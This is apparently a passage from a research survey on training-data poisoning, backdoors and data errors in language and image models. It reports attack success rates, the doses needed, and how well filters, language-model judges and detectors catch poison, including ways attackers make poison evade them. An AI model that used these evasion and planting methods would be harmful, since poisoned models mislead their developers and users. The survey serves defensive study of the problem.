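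The average success rate was 78.9%. Of the 900 attacks, 58.7% succeeded in every trial, while 17.4% succeeded in fewer than 40% of trials. Much of this difference depended on which picture was attacked. Xu and colleagues trained models on clean data and recorded how often each picture got the right label over the course of training. Attacks on the aeroplanes that the clean models labelled most reliably had a success rate of 47%, compared with 94% for those they labelled least reliably.

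The gap in success rates between easy and hard targets can widen when there is less poison. For pictures of dogs, an attack that altered 1% of the training images worked at least 96% of the time on both easy and hard targets. At 0.1%, it worked 66% of the time on easy targets and 26% on hard ones. An attacker who can choose an easy target may therefore need less poison, which leaves less for a detector to find.

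These attackers knew the training data and the model's design, so their success rates are probably higher than an outsider would achieve. The measure of difficulty also did not consistently predict success on a second dataset, which had 200 categories and few images in each. Still, the results are a good reason to distrust any single figure for how much poisoned data an attack needs.

### Ordinary error by dose

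Language models can tolerate a surprising amount of useless text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and added either strings of random letters or web pages with their words shuffled. The largest mixture had eight times as much shuffled text as normal text. They trained models on these mixtures and measured how well the models predicted cleaner text, such as educational pages.

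A model with 15 million parameters got worse when trained with either shuffled pages or random strings. But a model with 330 million parameters, given enough training, did better with shuffled pages than without them at every dose except the highest. At that dose, it was still improving when the experiment stopped. Shuffled pages retain some information, since "France" and "Paris" still appear on the same page. As model size grew, the gap between models trained with random strings and those trained without junk also narrowed.

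Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model has enough capacity to handle junk separately from normal text, and prove that this works in a simple linear model if the two kinds of input are fully distinguishable. Consistent with this explanation, the shuffled data in the experiment gave no advantage at the first word of a document, where a model can't yet tell whether the text is shuffled.

Further training on low-quality social media posts did more harm, but mostly when those posts made up a large share of the data. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on posts from Twitter, now X, and varied the share of junk, which they defined as short and very popular posts. The other posts were long and had no likes, replies or shares. The table shows the model's scores out of 100 on science questions that require reasoning and on tasks that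 involve long texts.

| Share of junk posts | Reasoning | Long texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 |

A junk share of 20% made almost no difference to either score. When Xing and colleagues instead defined junk by its content, such as clickbait and exaggerated claims, the reasoning score stayed within a point of its starting value at junk shares up to 80% and fell by about nine points at 100%. This training also used only these posts, whereas a developer would normally mix them with better material.

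Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, looked for a general rule. They corrupted a share ε of the pretraining text at random and compared the model's perplexity on clean text with that of a matching model trained without the corruption. They call this poisoning, but it has no target and so is closer to random error. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

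Δ ≈ C · ε^a.

The simplest theory predicts a = 2. Mixing in a small share ε of bad data moves the model's parameters by a distance proportional to ε. The clean model is at a minimum of the loss, where a small step raises the loss in proportion to the square of the step's length, so a tenth of the bad data should do a hundredth of the damage. In the experiments, however, a was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues attribute this to rare but informative examples. In their simplified model, a is always below 2, so small amounts of bad data do more damage than the simplest theory predicts.

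Even so, the rule is very different from the fixed count in the backdoor experiments. If a were 1, a share of 0.00016% would raise perplexity by only one ten-thousandth as much as a share of 1.6%. In a smaller experiment, *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) likewise found that adding more incorrect text to a small model's training data, without changing the amount of clean text, raised its loss on clean text only slightly.

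Errors affect a model more when they agree with one another. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on 5,000 mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model's score was the probability it gave the correct solution, as a percentage of the total it gave that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have produced. A model that copied the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. The largest model in this comparison, with 86 million parameters, scored 59.0% when the errors were random. It scored 48.8%, about the same as copying, when the wrong solutions to each type of problem all followed one false rule.

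This language-model result resembles the river example, in which scattered mistakes cancel out but a shared bias does not. The preference for truth was modest, though, and smaller models had none even when the errors were random. There was also an exception for one false rule of a different design, over which models slightly favored the correct solutions. Mohri and colleagues also expect that a model would learn the wrong capital of France if enough documents repeated it. They did not test this, but they searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions on four subjects and found at least ten times as many pages supporting the right answer as contradicting it.

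The evidence on low doses in fine-tuning is less clear. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on incorrect advice in one field could make it behave badly on unrelated topics, depending on the fraction of incorrect examples. Subtly wrong advice, which is harder to detect, had slightly more of this effect than obviously wrong advice. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on data that was between 10% and 90% correct, and found that it recovered reliably only when at least half the examples were correct. However, they describe the effect of 10% to 25% incorrect data as insignificant in their results section and dramatic in their conclusion.

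When a model is trained with rewards, the errors can come from the program that scores its answers. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) found that random scoring errors mainly slowed learning until the error rate passed a threshold, above which the model learned to prefer wrong answers. Angluin and Laird's customs official faces a similar limit at an error rate of one half.

### False claims about a narrow subject

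Most of these experiments measured general ability, to which all the good text in the corpus contributes. A false claim about an obscure drug competes only with the other documents about that drug, so a few documents could be enough to teach it to a model, whether or not anyone planted them.

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false content with no trigger. At a dose of 1,000, the models gave the false answer 95.8% to 100% of the time when asked directly. But in a game that depended on the same facts, false choices rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points compared with models trained on matching true content. The effect of a dose of false content therefore depends on the task, and a model's answers to direct questions can be a poor guide to how that content affects its decisions.

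In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues planted false medical information in a language model's training data. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that summarises the study, the false material made up 0.001% of the data. Harmful answers to prompts designed to elicit them rose by 4.8%, but scores on standard language benchmarks did not change, so a developer relying on those benchmarks would have had no warning. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that benchmark scores cannot be the main sign that a medical model is safe.

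Alber and colleagues found a check that worked better. They compared the models' answers with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases, and caught 91.9% of the harmful answers. The check examined the answers and not the training data, so a developer could not have used it to identify which documents to remove.

The study also shows that the attacker's intention may make little difference to detection. The planted articles contained false medical claims that a sincere believer in a useless treatment could also have written, and the knowledge graph would flag a model's false answer in either case. Eric Oermann of NYU Langone, whose team carried out the research, told the hospital that models are vulnerable to low-quality and inaccurate information because they rely heavily on unverified data. Planted documents of this kind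 need no unusual phrase or odd format that would set them apart from honest misinformation, so the usual argument for why attacks are easier to catch hardly applies.

### What rarity does to a detector

A made-up example shows how much the number of bad documents affects a detector's precision. Suppose a corpus contains 100 million documents, and the detector flags 99% of bad documents and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. In one case, 250 documents are poisoned and the rest are good. In the other, nobody has attacked the corpus, but 10 million documents are unreliable.

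| | 250 poisoned documents | 10 million unreliable documents |
|---|---|---|
| Bad documents flagged | about 248 | 9.9 million |
| Good documents flagged | about 1 million | 900,000 |
| Precision | about 0.025% | about 92% |
| Bad documents missed | 2 or 3 | 100,000 |

The detector is equally good in both cases, but a flagged document is almost certainly innocent in the first and almost certainly bad in the second. If π is the share of documents that are bad, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate, then

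precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

When π is tiny, the second term in the denominator dominates unless F is tiny too. In the first case, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about one in 400,000 good documents for half of the documents it flags to be poisoned.

Filtering can still work when precision is low, because the developer could delete everything the detector flags and lose only 1% of the good documents. Developers already discard far more than that. According to Mohri and colleagues, DCLM-Baseline, a heavily filtered public dataset, keeps only about 1% of Common Crawl. When they applied the same filters to their own sample, 2.1% of the text remained. Deleting the million flagged documents would leave two or three of the 250 poisoned ones, and Souly and colleagues found that 100 were too few. To get 250 past this filter, an attacker would have to plant about 25,000.

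The weak point of this reply is the assumed detection rate. Poisoned documents from one attack tend to resemble one another, so a detector may catch nearly all of them or nearly none. A 99% detection rate across many attacks could mean that the detector misses every document in one attack out of a hundred. An attacker who can test documents against a similar detector will look for an attack of that kind.

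Deletion can also do harm that the 1% figure doesn't show. If the good documents a filter removes are mostly in one dialect or about one subject, the filter skews the training data. Experiments by Mohri and colleagues suggest that large models with enough training can learn from much of the text that filters now discard, so false alarms would do more harm as computing power grows.

Precision matters most to a developer who wants to know whether an attack took place. At a minute per document, one person would need over eight years of full-time work to check the million flagged documents for the 248 poisoned ones, and might not recognise them when looking at each document separately.

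## Searching training data for poison

The made-up example assumed that its filter caught 99% of poisoned documents. Real data-level methods look for a particular feature, such as an odd word, an unusual position among the other examples, or content that a reviewer finds suspicious. They work well when the poison has that feature but often fail otherwise.

### Odd words and outlying examples

The simplest method counts words. The developer compares how often each word occurs in the suspect dataset with how often it occurs in a similar reference dataset, and removes every example containing a word whose ratio is too high. If f_S(w) and f_R(w) are the word's shares of all words in the suspect and reference datasets, its score is roughly

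f_S(w) / f_R(w),

with a small constant added to the denominator for words that the reference lacks. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, set the threshold so that the filter would flag at most 5% of a clean calibration dataset. They then tried it on a standard backdoor whose poisoned examples all contained the same odd inserted token. It flagged every poisoned example and no clean ones. The common intuition fits this case very well.

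Filters that check one sentence at a time can't use this repetition. ONION, an older defence normally applied to the prompts users send to a finished model, deletes words that make a sentence much less predictable. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ONION on four question-answering datasets. It cut the success rate of a backdoor triggered by odd tokens from 85% to 6% on one dataset but left it above 90% on the other three. When the trigger was a style of writing, with no unusual word to delete, the attack still worked at least 92% of the time on every dataset. ONION also deleted words the models needed, and their accuracy fell by 8 to 25 percentage points.

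Other methods look for examples that stand out from the rest. The developer converts each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Software then searches the embeddings for small clusters, isolated points or directions with too much variation. Tran and colleagues' spectral method is one of these methods. Zhao and colleagues point out that such comparisons can fail when very few examples are poisoned or when most are.

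Zhao and colleagues' own method scores each example separately. It calculates the example's gradient, which is the set of adjustments that training on the example would make to the model, and measures how widely those adjustments are spread. Singular value decomposition splits the gradient into directions of different strengths, and the method keeps the 16 strongest. If pⱼ is direction j's share of their total strength, the score is

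H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16.

The score is 0 if one direction accounts for everything and 1 if all 16 directions are equally strong. Zhao and colleagues reason that a clean example uses few directions because it mostly reinforces what the model already does. A poisoned example, they argue, uses more because it must preserve the normal task and also teach the extra behaviour. If the distribution of scores has two peaks, the method sets its threshold at the lowest point between them.

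With 10% of the fine-tuning data poisoned, this method caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of four datasets and four backdoors. It raised many false alarms too. On one dataset its F1 score, a common summary of precision P and detection rate D, was 70% to 73%. Since

F1 = 2PD / (P + D),

a detection rate of 100% means that precision was between 54% and 58%, and that the method flagged 8% to 10% of the clean examples. The test was also a favourable one, because all four backdoors taught the model to add the same fixed text to its answers. It is weak evidence about poison that has no fixed output.

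### Review by a language model

A developer can also have a language model read the data. Draganov and colleagues used GPT-5.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, in two stages. The model first read up to 1,000 examples and listed any suspicious themes, then checked every example against the list. In a second version, called the oracle, they skipped the first stage and told the model exactly how the attack worked and what it was for. They gave the word filter a corresponding advantage by using a clean version of the same dataset as its reference.

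The table shows the share of examples that each filter flagged. The first row gives false alarms and the others give detection rates. Ranges cover poisons with four different targets.

| Examples | Word counts | Language model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 3.6% | 7.8% |
| Backdoor with an odd inserted token | 100% | 100% |
| Poison that gives the model a harmful persona (oracle) | 100% | 100% |
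| Poison in ordinary-looking examples about food (oracle) | 0% | 100% |
| Subtler poison | 4.1–5.1% | 0.1–1.2% |
| Subtler poison (oracle) | 4.3–5.4% | 1.4–5.8% |

Counting words found none of the examples about food, but a judge told about the attack identified them all. In another test, Draganov and colleagues rebuilt two attacks that hide information in harmless-looking answers and gave a GPT-5 judge the code. For each attack, the judge flagged all 1,035 poisoned examples and none of the 1,035 clean ones.

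Automatic reviewers usually score quality and don't check for attacks. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, measured how quality filtering affects harmful fine-tuning data. Openly harmful examples often scored low, so stricter filters generally removed more of them, although some survived even very strict filtering. In one test, harmful examples made up a larger share of the data after filtering, because the filter had removed a larger share of the clean examples. Harmful examples that looked benign scored much like ordinary ones, so a developer could remove them only by also discarding a lot of good data.

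### A poison that filters cannot find

The subtler poison in the table makes a model favour a particular religion, country or political leader, but its examples look like brief answers to everyday requests. The filters flagged about the same share of it as of clean data, so they hardly detected it. The oracle judge had full knowledge of the attack, but this barely helped because it flagged examples with some connection to the target, and there were few of those.

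Draganov and colleagues then trained a classifier on known poisoned examples, which a real developer could do only after finding some. It sorted examples into five classes, one for clean data and one for each target, and was right 30% to 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They removed every example it did not label clean and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 Mini on the rest. This stopped one of the four attacks, the one whose examples the classifier recognised best. In the other three, the model still named the attacker's target in 34% to 56% of its answers to questions about its favourites.

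Methods that search embeddings did no better. After spectral filtering, the model named the four targets between 36% and 78% of the time, the same range as when Draganov and colleagues removed a tenth of the data at random. The test was slightly unfair to the spectral method, because they took the embeddings from a general-purpose sentence model, whereas Tran and colleagues take them from a network trained on the suspect data.

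Rewriting every training example avoids the need to identify the poisoned ones. Draganov and colleagues had GPT-5.1-mini paraphrase each answer, which should remove anything that depends on exact wording. Models trained on the paraphrased data still named the target in 36% of answers, averaged over four models and four targets, compared with 56% after random removal and 0.25% after training on clean data. Paraphrasing worked better than any other defence in the comparison, but most of the effect remained.

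These results are weaker evidence against filtering than they seem. In the default setup the whole dataset was poisoned, so an outlier detector had no clean majority to compare it with. The effect also depended on the poisoned share of the data, whereas the backdoors studied by Souly and colleagues depended on the number of poisoned documents. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as one with 4,000 and 6,000. An attacker would have to supply a large part of the fine-tuning data, which takes far more access than adding a few examples. The answers were all short, so the results apply only where a developer wants short answers. Draganov and colleagues thought the examples looked harmless, but they did not formally test whether human reviewers would spot a pattern.

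The finished models were easier to detect, at least when the preference was always active. Draganov and colleagues asked each model a few direct questions, such as where its loyalties lay, and used GPT-5 to judge whether something was wrong. GPT-5 flagged the poisoned models in 100% of cases and a clean control in 30%, but it identified the specific slant in only 0% to 60% of cases, depending on the model. Petri, a tool that uses one language model to question another, gave the poisoned models and the control similar scores.

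Direct questioning did much worse on backdoored models, which showed the preference only in a particular context. It raised suspicion in 0%, 10% and 20% of cases for three of the models, compared with 10% for the control, and it never identified a backdoor. For the fourth model, it raised suspicion in 80% of cases. Only the fourth model came from the same family as the control, so the comparison is less reliable for the other three.

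### Poison in crowdsourced fine-tuning data

Poison can also escape detection when it makes up a small share of the data. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied an attack in which a contributor to a shared fine-tuning dataset tries to make the finished model reveal other contributors' questions. They mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary mathematics examples and ran each of three detectors of unusual text on the questions alone, the answers alone, and both together. They let the detectors flag 2% of the data, roughly the true share of poison, a figure a real developer would not know.

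The best F1 score, 0.378, came from a detector run only on the answers. It found 39% of the poison with a precision of 37%, whereas flagging examples at random would have given about 2% on both measures. The same detector found none of the poison when run only on the questions. A language model judge, which checked each example for relevance, safety and privacy among other things, found about 4% of the poison. Its precision of 1.7% implies that it flagged clean examples about as often as poisoned ones.

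Furukawa and Oprea attribute the failure to how ordinary the poisoned examples are, since they are relevant to the subject and contain no harmful or garbled text. Removing only some of the poisoned examples may also do little good. In one experiment, 50 of them raised the share of questions the attacker could recover almost word for word to 3.7 times its normal level, and the best detector would have left about 60 in place.

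### Planted comments in web data

Pretraining filters have a different problem, because they usually score whole pages and an outsider may control only a small part of a page. Graf and colleagues estimated how often text planted in a comment section would end up in a pretraining dataset. They simulated this with stored pages from Common Crawl, replacing existing comments with planted ones that averaged about 38 words in total, then running the pages through the filters of Dolma 3, an open dataset.

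They broke the journey into three steps.

1. Of 181,857 sampled pages, 3.4% had comments.
2. The software that extracts plain text from a page captured 71.9% of the planted comments.
3. Of the pages with captured comments, 5.5% survived filtering. Rules about features such as length and repetition let through 28.8%, a check for English let through 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier accepted 47.1% of the rest.

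The overall chance is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or about 0.13%. This sounds small, but Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3.

The filters hardly distinguished poisoned pages from pages with real people's comments. Poisoned pages survived at a rate of 5.5% and the others at 7.2%, and Graf and colleagues found no significant difference between the two. As a poison detector, the filtering had a detection rate of 94.5% and a false alarm rate of 92.8%.

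The likely reason is that a short comment has little influence on the score of a whole page. In a further test, Graf and colleagues had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, using the filters' results as feedback, but the comments did not survive significantly more often. If the rest of the page determines whether it passes the filters, an attacker gains little from better wording, and a developer can't rely on the filters to react to the wording of the poison.

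At a 0.13% chance per page, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the dataset, and Graf and colleagues consider that feasible. It may be harder, because the 3.4% includes sites that require an account. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 23% accepted them from people without an account, which would lower the overall chance to about 0.03% for an attacker who didn't create accounts. Sites may also block automated posts in ways that stored pages don't show. The 250 poisoned documents in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model averaged about 1,700 tokens each, so 250 short comments might not do the same damage.

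The effect of planted comments also faded during later training. Graf and colleagues trained models on data in which 0.1% of all tokens came from text favouring one of two rival companies. The largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, then favoured that company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After fine-tuning on clean data, the gap fell to 2.6 points.

Sometimes the way developers collect data keeps poison out without any detection. Graf and colleagues checked more than a million advertising slots in stored copies of web pages and found no text advertisements, because most advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's code. Poisoned text in an advertisement would therefore not reach a dataset built from those copies.

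Rewriting, which some developers use to turn messy web pages into cleaner prose, removes some kinds of poison much better than others. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite poisoned pages, one paragraph at a time, in the style of Wikipedia. Gibberish survived on 1.2% of pages, and passages repeated word for word survived on 1.0%, but claims that one company or product was better than another survived on 65.3%. In a test with harmful answers attached to a trigger, the trigger survived on 6.7% of pages and the harmful content on 70%. Paraphrasing is meant to preserve meaning, so poison that works through its meaning mostly survives.

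All these figures come from one open set of filters, and commercial developers' filters may behave differently. Graf and colleagues suggest remedies that rely largely on provenance and don't require the planted text to look odd. A developer could remove comments or filter them separately, give less weight to pages where anyone can post, or compare copies of a page from different dates and treat newly added comments as riskier.

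### Assuming more about the attack

Two methods for image data have much higher detection rates, but both depend on stronger assumptions. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) relies on the argument that effective poison should leave shared patterns in the data. It measures six of these patterns in pictures paired with text, including how often a phrase recurs and whether similar pictures have similar captions. It then ranks the examples in several ways, looks for those near the top of more than one ranking, and automatically sets how many to remove.

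Across 19 attack set-ups, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. The best competing filter removed 46.9% of the poison and 23% of the clean data. In 13 of the 19 set-ups, the attack had an effect of at most 1% after training on the filtered data.

A high detection rate did not always stop the attack. In one case TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison, but the attack's success rate still rose from 93.1% to 94%. TraceGuard also failed to detect one attack at any of the four poison shares tested below 5%. This is a serious weakness for web data, where a few hundred poisoned documents make up far less than 5% of the total.

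Attackers who knew how TraceGuard worked had mixed results. One modified attack reduced the detection rate to 1%, but the changes weakened the attack, which worked only 8% of the time even with no defence. Another reduced the detection rate to 13% and worked 16.5% of the time after filtering, up from 1.6% before the attacker adapted. The first result supports the idea that more influential poison is easier to detect, but the second shows that an attacker can make poison harder to detect without losing all of its influence.

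TraceGuard also removed examples from datasets that contained no poison, 5% to 10% when the data came from a single source and 20% when it came from a mixture of sources. Shared patterns are common in unpoisoned data. A developer can use the method to clean a dataset, but can't treat what it removes as evidence of an attack.

The other method starts from examples whose status the developer already knows. Older defences of this type compare the data with a set of examples that the developer has verified as clean. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, add a few verified poisons. Their default set for CIFAR-10 has 22 images, made up of two clean ones from each of the ten categories and two poisoned ones. A network trained on a different dataset measures how similar each remaining image is to each of the 22. If sᵢⱼ is the similarity between image i and verified image j, and gⱼ is 1 for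 a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, the estimated chance that image i is poisoned is

ĝᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τsᵢⱼ)gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τsᵢⱼ).

The constant τ controls how much the closest matches dominate. The developer removes every image with a score of at least 0.5.

Against three attacks without triggers, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images on average and cut the attacks' success rates to 5% or less. Between 35% and 51% of the images it removed were clean, but it removed no more than 2% of the dataset. It was less effective against four backdoors, which still worked 13% to 46% of the time. SAGE also removed roughly 1,500 to 2,200 clean images when its clean examples were chosen at random without balancing them across categories, compared with about 200 when they were balanced.

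The developer has to find the first two poisoned images. If 1% of the dataset is poisoned, a perfect inspector would need to check about 200 images on average. But Han and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images that had subtle changes and correct labels. At that rate, inspectors would need to check about 1,400 images. If 250 documents in a corpus of 100 million were poisoned, even a perfect inspector would have to read about 800,000 to find two.

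Mistakes in the verified set can also make detection worse. The same earlier study found that one older detector did worse than chance when its reference set of 100 supposedly clean images included a single poisoned one. Han and colleagues did not test how well SAGE works when the verified set contains such mistakes, or when an attacker makes the poisoned images less similar to one another. SAGE is therefore most useful after an investigation has confirmed some poison and the developer wants to find the rest.

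### Which poisons get caught

Poison is easiest to catch when its examples share a feature that clean data lacks, such as an odd token, a fixed output or a stretch of gibberish. Openly harmful content is also fairly easy to catch, since reviewers and quality filters tend to reject it whether or not anyone suspects an attack. Poison is difficult to catch when every example would be acceptable on its own and the developer has no confirmed poison for comparison.

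To evade the filters, an attacker often has to poison more data or accept a weaker attack. Draganov and colleagues had to poison a large share of the fine-tuning data to plant preferences in a model, and one of the attacks adapted to TraceGuard lost most of its effect. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents, but those documents taught the model to produce gibberish, which rewriting almost always removes.

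False claims about a narrow subject, such as the medical misinformation that Alber and colleagues planted, can do harm even when they make up a tiny share of the training data, and rewriting the data would probably preserve most of them. To catch them, a developer has to check whether they are true.

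## Searching training data for error and slant

Ordinary bad data, like poisoned data, is often hard to find because software can rarely check whether the data is true and can only look for conflicts. It can often find a wrong label, because the label conflicts with the item it describes. But a false sentence in well-written prose may conflict only with facts outside the document, and a slanted collection may contain no false sentences.

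### Wrong labels

A label is an answer that someone has attached to an item, such as "negative" for a film review. Developers use labelled data to train quality filters and to test finished models.

Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, find wrong labels by training a model to predict them. They take a pretrained language model, fine-tune it on one part of a labelled dataset, and apply it to another part. If the model gives the recorded label y of item x a probability of p(y | x), the item's loss is

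L = −log p(y | x).

Suppose a review is labelled "positive". Its loss is 0.05 if the model gives "positive" a 95% chance, and 3.9 if the model gives it a 2% chance. People then check the items from highest loss to lowest. The loss is out-of-sample, meaning that the model has not trained on the items it scores. If it had, it might have memorised the wrong labels, which would then have a low loss.

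Researchers often test such methods by replacing correct labels at random, which makes the errors unrealistically easy to find. Chong and colleagues instead used datasets in which several people had labelled each item, and replaced some final labels with ones from people who had disagreed. The random errors had high losses that set them apart from correct labels, but the losses of the human errors overlapped much more with those of correct labels. Real errors in a collection of film reviews showed the same overlap. Human errors depend on what the text says, so a model can learn them along with the task.

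In one test, 5% of the labels were human mistakes. People used the average of three models' predictions to choose which items to check, and checked as many items as there were mistakes. They found 66% of the mistakes in a set of tweets labelled with each word's part of speech, and 46% in a set of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other. Checking twice as many items raised these figures to 88% and 68%. Furukawa and Oprea's detectors also flagged about as many examples as there were poisoned ones, and the best found 39% of the poisoned examples. Human labelling mistakes were somewhat easier to find than that well-disguised poison, but much harder to find than the unusual inserted token that Draganov and colleagues' word filter caught every time.

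Mistakes that many people share are even harder to find. A majority vote of crowdworkers disagreed with the experts' labels for the tweets on 20% of the labels. When Chong and colleagues used the crowd's labels, the method found only 48% of the mistakes, even though people checked a fifth of the data. A model trained and tested on these labels appeared to be 89.3% accurate, but it was only 82.0% accurate on the experts' labels, because it had learned some of the crowd's mistakes and the test counted them as correct. With the 5% of scattered mistakes, the test instead understated the model's accuracy, giving 89.3% when the true figure was 92.8%.

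Chong and colleagues then corrected the highest-ranked labels in the data they used to choose and test models. After this, the measured accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of the true figure for the scattered mistakes, but still 6.5 points off for the crowd's shared mistakes. A shared bias is therefore harder to remove than scattered mistakes, even in labelled data, where detection is easiest.

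Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared 25 variants of label-error detectors on images and tables of data. The most consistent one records the probability that a network gives each label during every pass through the training data, and averages these over all the passes. If p̄ₖ is the average for label k and y is the recorded label, the score is

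max over k ≠ y of (log p̄ₖ) − log p̄ᵧ.

For example, a photograph labelled "dog" might get an average of 30% for "dog" and 60% for "cat". Its score is log 2, or about 0.7, and any positive score means that another label had a higher average. This network trains on the same photographs it scores. It can still expose mistakes in the early passes because networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual wrong labels. Pickler and colleagues found that out-of-sample scoring gave no consistent advantage, but they left out detectors that start from a pretrained model, such as the one for text.

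The table shows what share of the errors this detector missed when it flagged as many images as there were errors.

| Images | Source of the errors | Share of labels wrong | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Random replacement | 20% | 7.2% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Random replacement | 50% | 5.7% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10N) | People, combined labels | 9% | 23.4% |
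| Small photographs (CIFAR-10N) | People, least accurate labels | 40% | 12.6% |
| Clothing | Real errors | 38% | 28.4% |
| Food | Real errors | 19% | 35.1% |

The detector missed a larger share of the human errors. Part of the difference comes from the measure, because a detector allowed to flag only 9% of the images would miss 91% of the errors by guessing, while one allowed to flag 40% would miss 60%. But the 40% human-error row has a share of wrong labels between those of the two random-replacement rows, and the detector still missed about twice as many errors there.

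The kind of data can matter even more. With 20% of labels replaced at random, the same detector missed 0.2% of the errors in a table about mushrooms and 31% in a table of fetal heart-rate measurements. No single figure describes how easy wrong labels are to find, and the same is true of poison.

### Errors in datasets that people made with care

Common benchmarks contain wrong labels, even though researchers have good reason to be careful with the datasets they use to compare models. Estimates cited by Chong and colleagues put the share of wrong labels at 1% to 5%, with some as high as 20%.

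These figures depend on what counts as an error. Chong and colleagues asked paid workers to check 1,310 film reviews that an older detector had flagged. The workers upheld the original label for 769 of them, agreed on a different label for 183, and reached no majority on the other 358. The study counts both of the last two groups as errors, which gives the older detector a precision of 41%. If only the 183 relabeled reviews count, its precision is 14%.

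Some errors are far less ambiguous. DetectRL, a 2024 dataset, is used to test programs that try to tell human writing from machine writing. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) found machine text in 336 of the 1,008 records marked as human in one of DetectRL's evaluation sets, and in 10,847 of the 32,574 in the corresponding training set. Both shares are almost exactly a third, which suggests a processing error rather than many separate mistakes.

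Shill and Nandi confirmed the error by matching the records to the source files, which had the correct labels, and comparing three-character sequences. This check is simple but requires the source files. A saboteur who could alter the processing software might have produced the same mislabelled records, so no one could tell from the records alone whether the error was deliberate.

### False statements in fluent text

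Pretraining text usually has no labels, so a detector can't search for wrong ones. A developer can still measure a document's perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts its text, but a predictable document may be false. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, examined Poison Fountain, a web service that feeds faulty text and code to the crawlers that collect training data. Three reviewers read a random sample of 158 of its text documents and found at least one defect, such as an invented fact or broken logic, in 110. Yet the service's text had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for a sample from FineWeb, a filtered public dataset of web pages. A filter that removed the least predictable text would therefore tend to remove FineWeb pages first.

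Many quality filters measure how closely a document resembles writing that the developer has chosen as good. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for its language model GPT-3 (2020). This classifier learns to tell books, Wikipedia articles and web pages popular on Reddit from random pages in Common Crawl, using only words and short word sequences. The rebuilt version was right 92% of the time on text it had not seen, but it had only learned to recognise a text's source.

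Gururangan and colleagues applied the filter to opinion articles from American high school newspapers. With length and other features held constant, an article about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food. An article twice as long scored about 9 points higher, and one that used words such as "I" or "you" scored 5 points lower. The filter's scores did not match ratings of how factual news sources are, so a long false article about an election could easily score higher than a short true one about food.

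Zhang and colleagues tested newer filters on code from Poison Fountain. Their reviewers found defects in 109 of 164 code documents from the service (66.5%). The researchers then ran the service's code through the filters that prepared training data for StarCoder2, an open model for programming. The filters rejected 6.4% of this code, compared with 5.0% of unfiltered files from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Among the audited documents that passed, 65.2% were defective, almost the same share as before filtering.

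The StarCoder2 filters check a file's form, and 99.7% of the service's code had valid syntax. The code also referred to missing software components less often than code from an established public dataset (3.0% versus 10.0%). Tidy but broken code from an honest programmer would pass the same checks.

The results for text look better at first. The table shows the share that passed the filters of three public datasets.

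| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

FineWeb's and DCLM-Baseline's filters removed most of the faulty text, but they also removed a similar or larger share of the real documentation. Most of the Poison Fountain text they removed had broken a single rule, which requires most words in a document to contain a letter. Technical writing often breaks this rule whether or not it is accurate.

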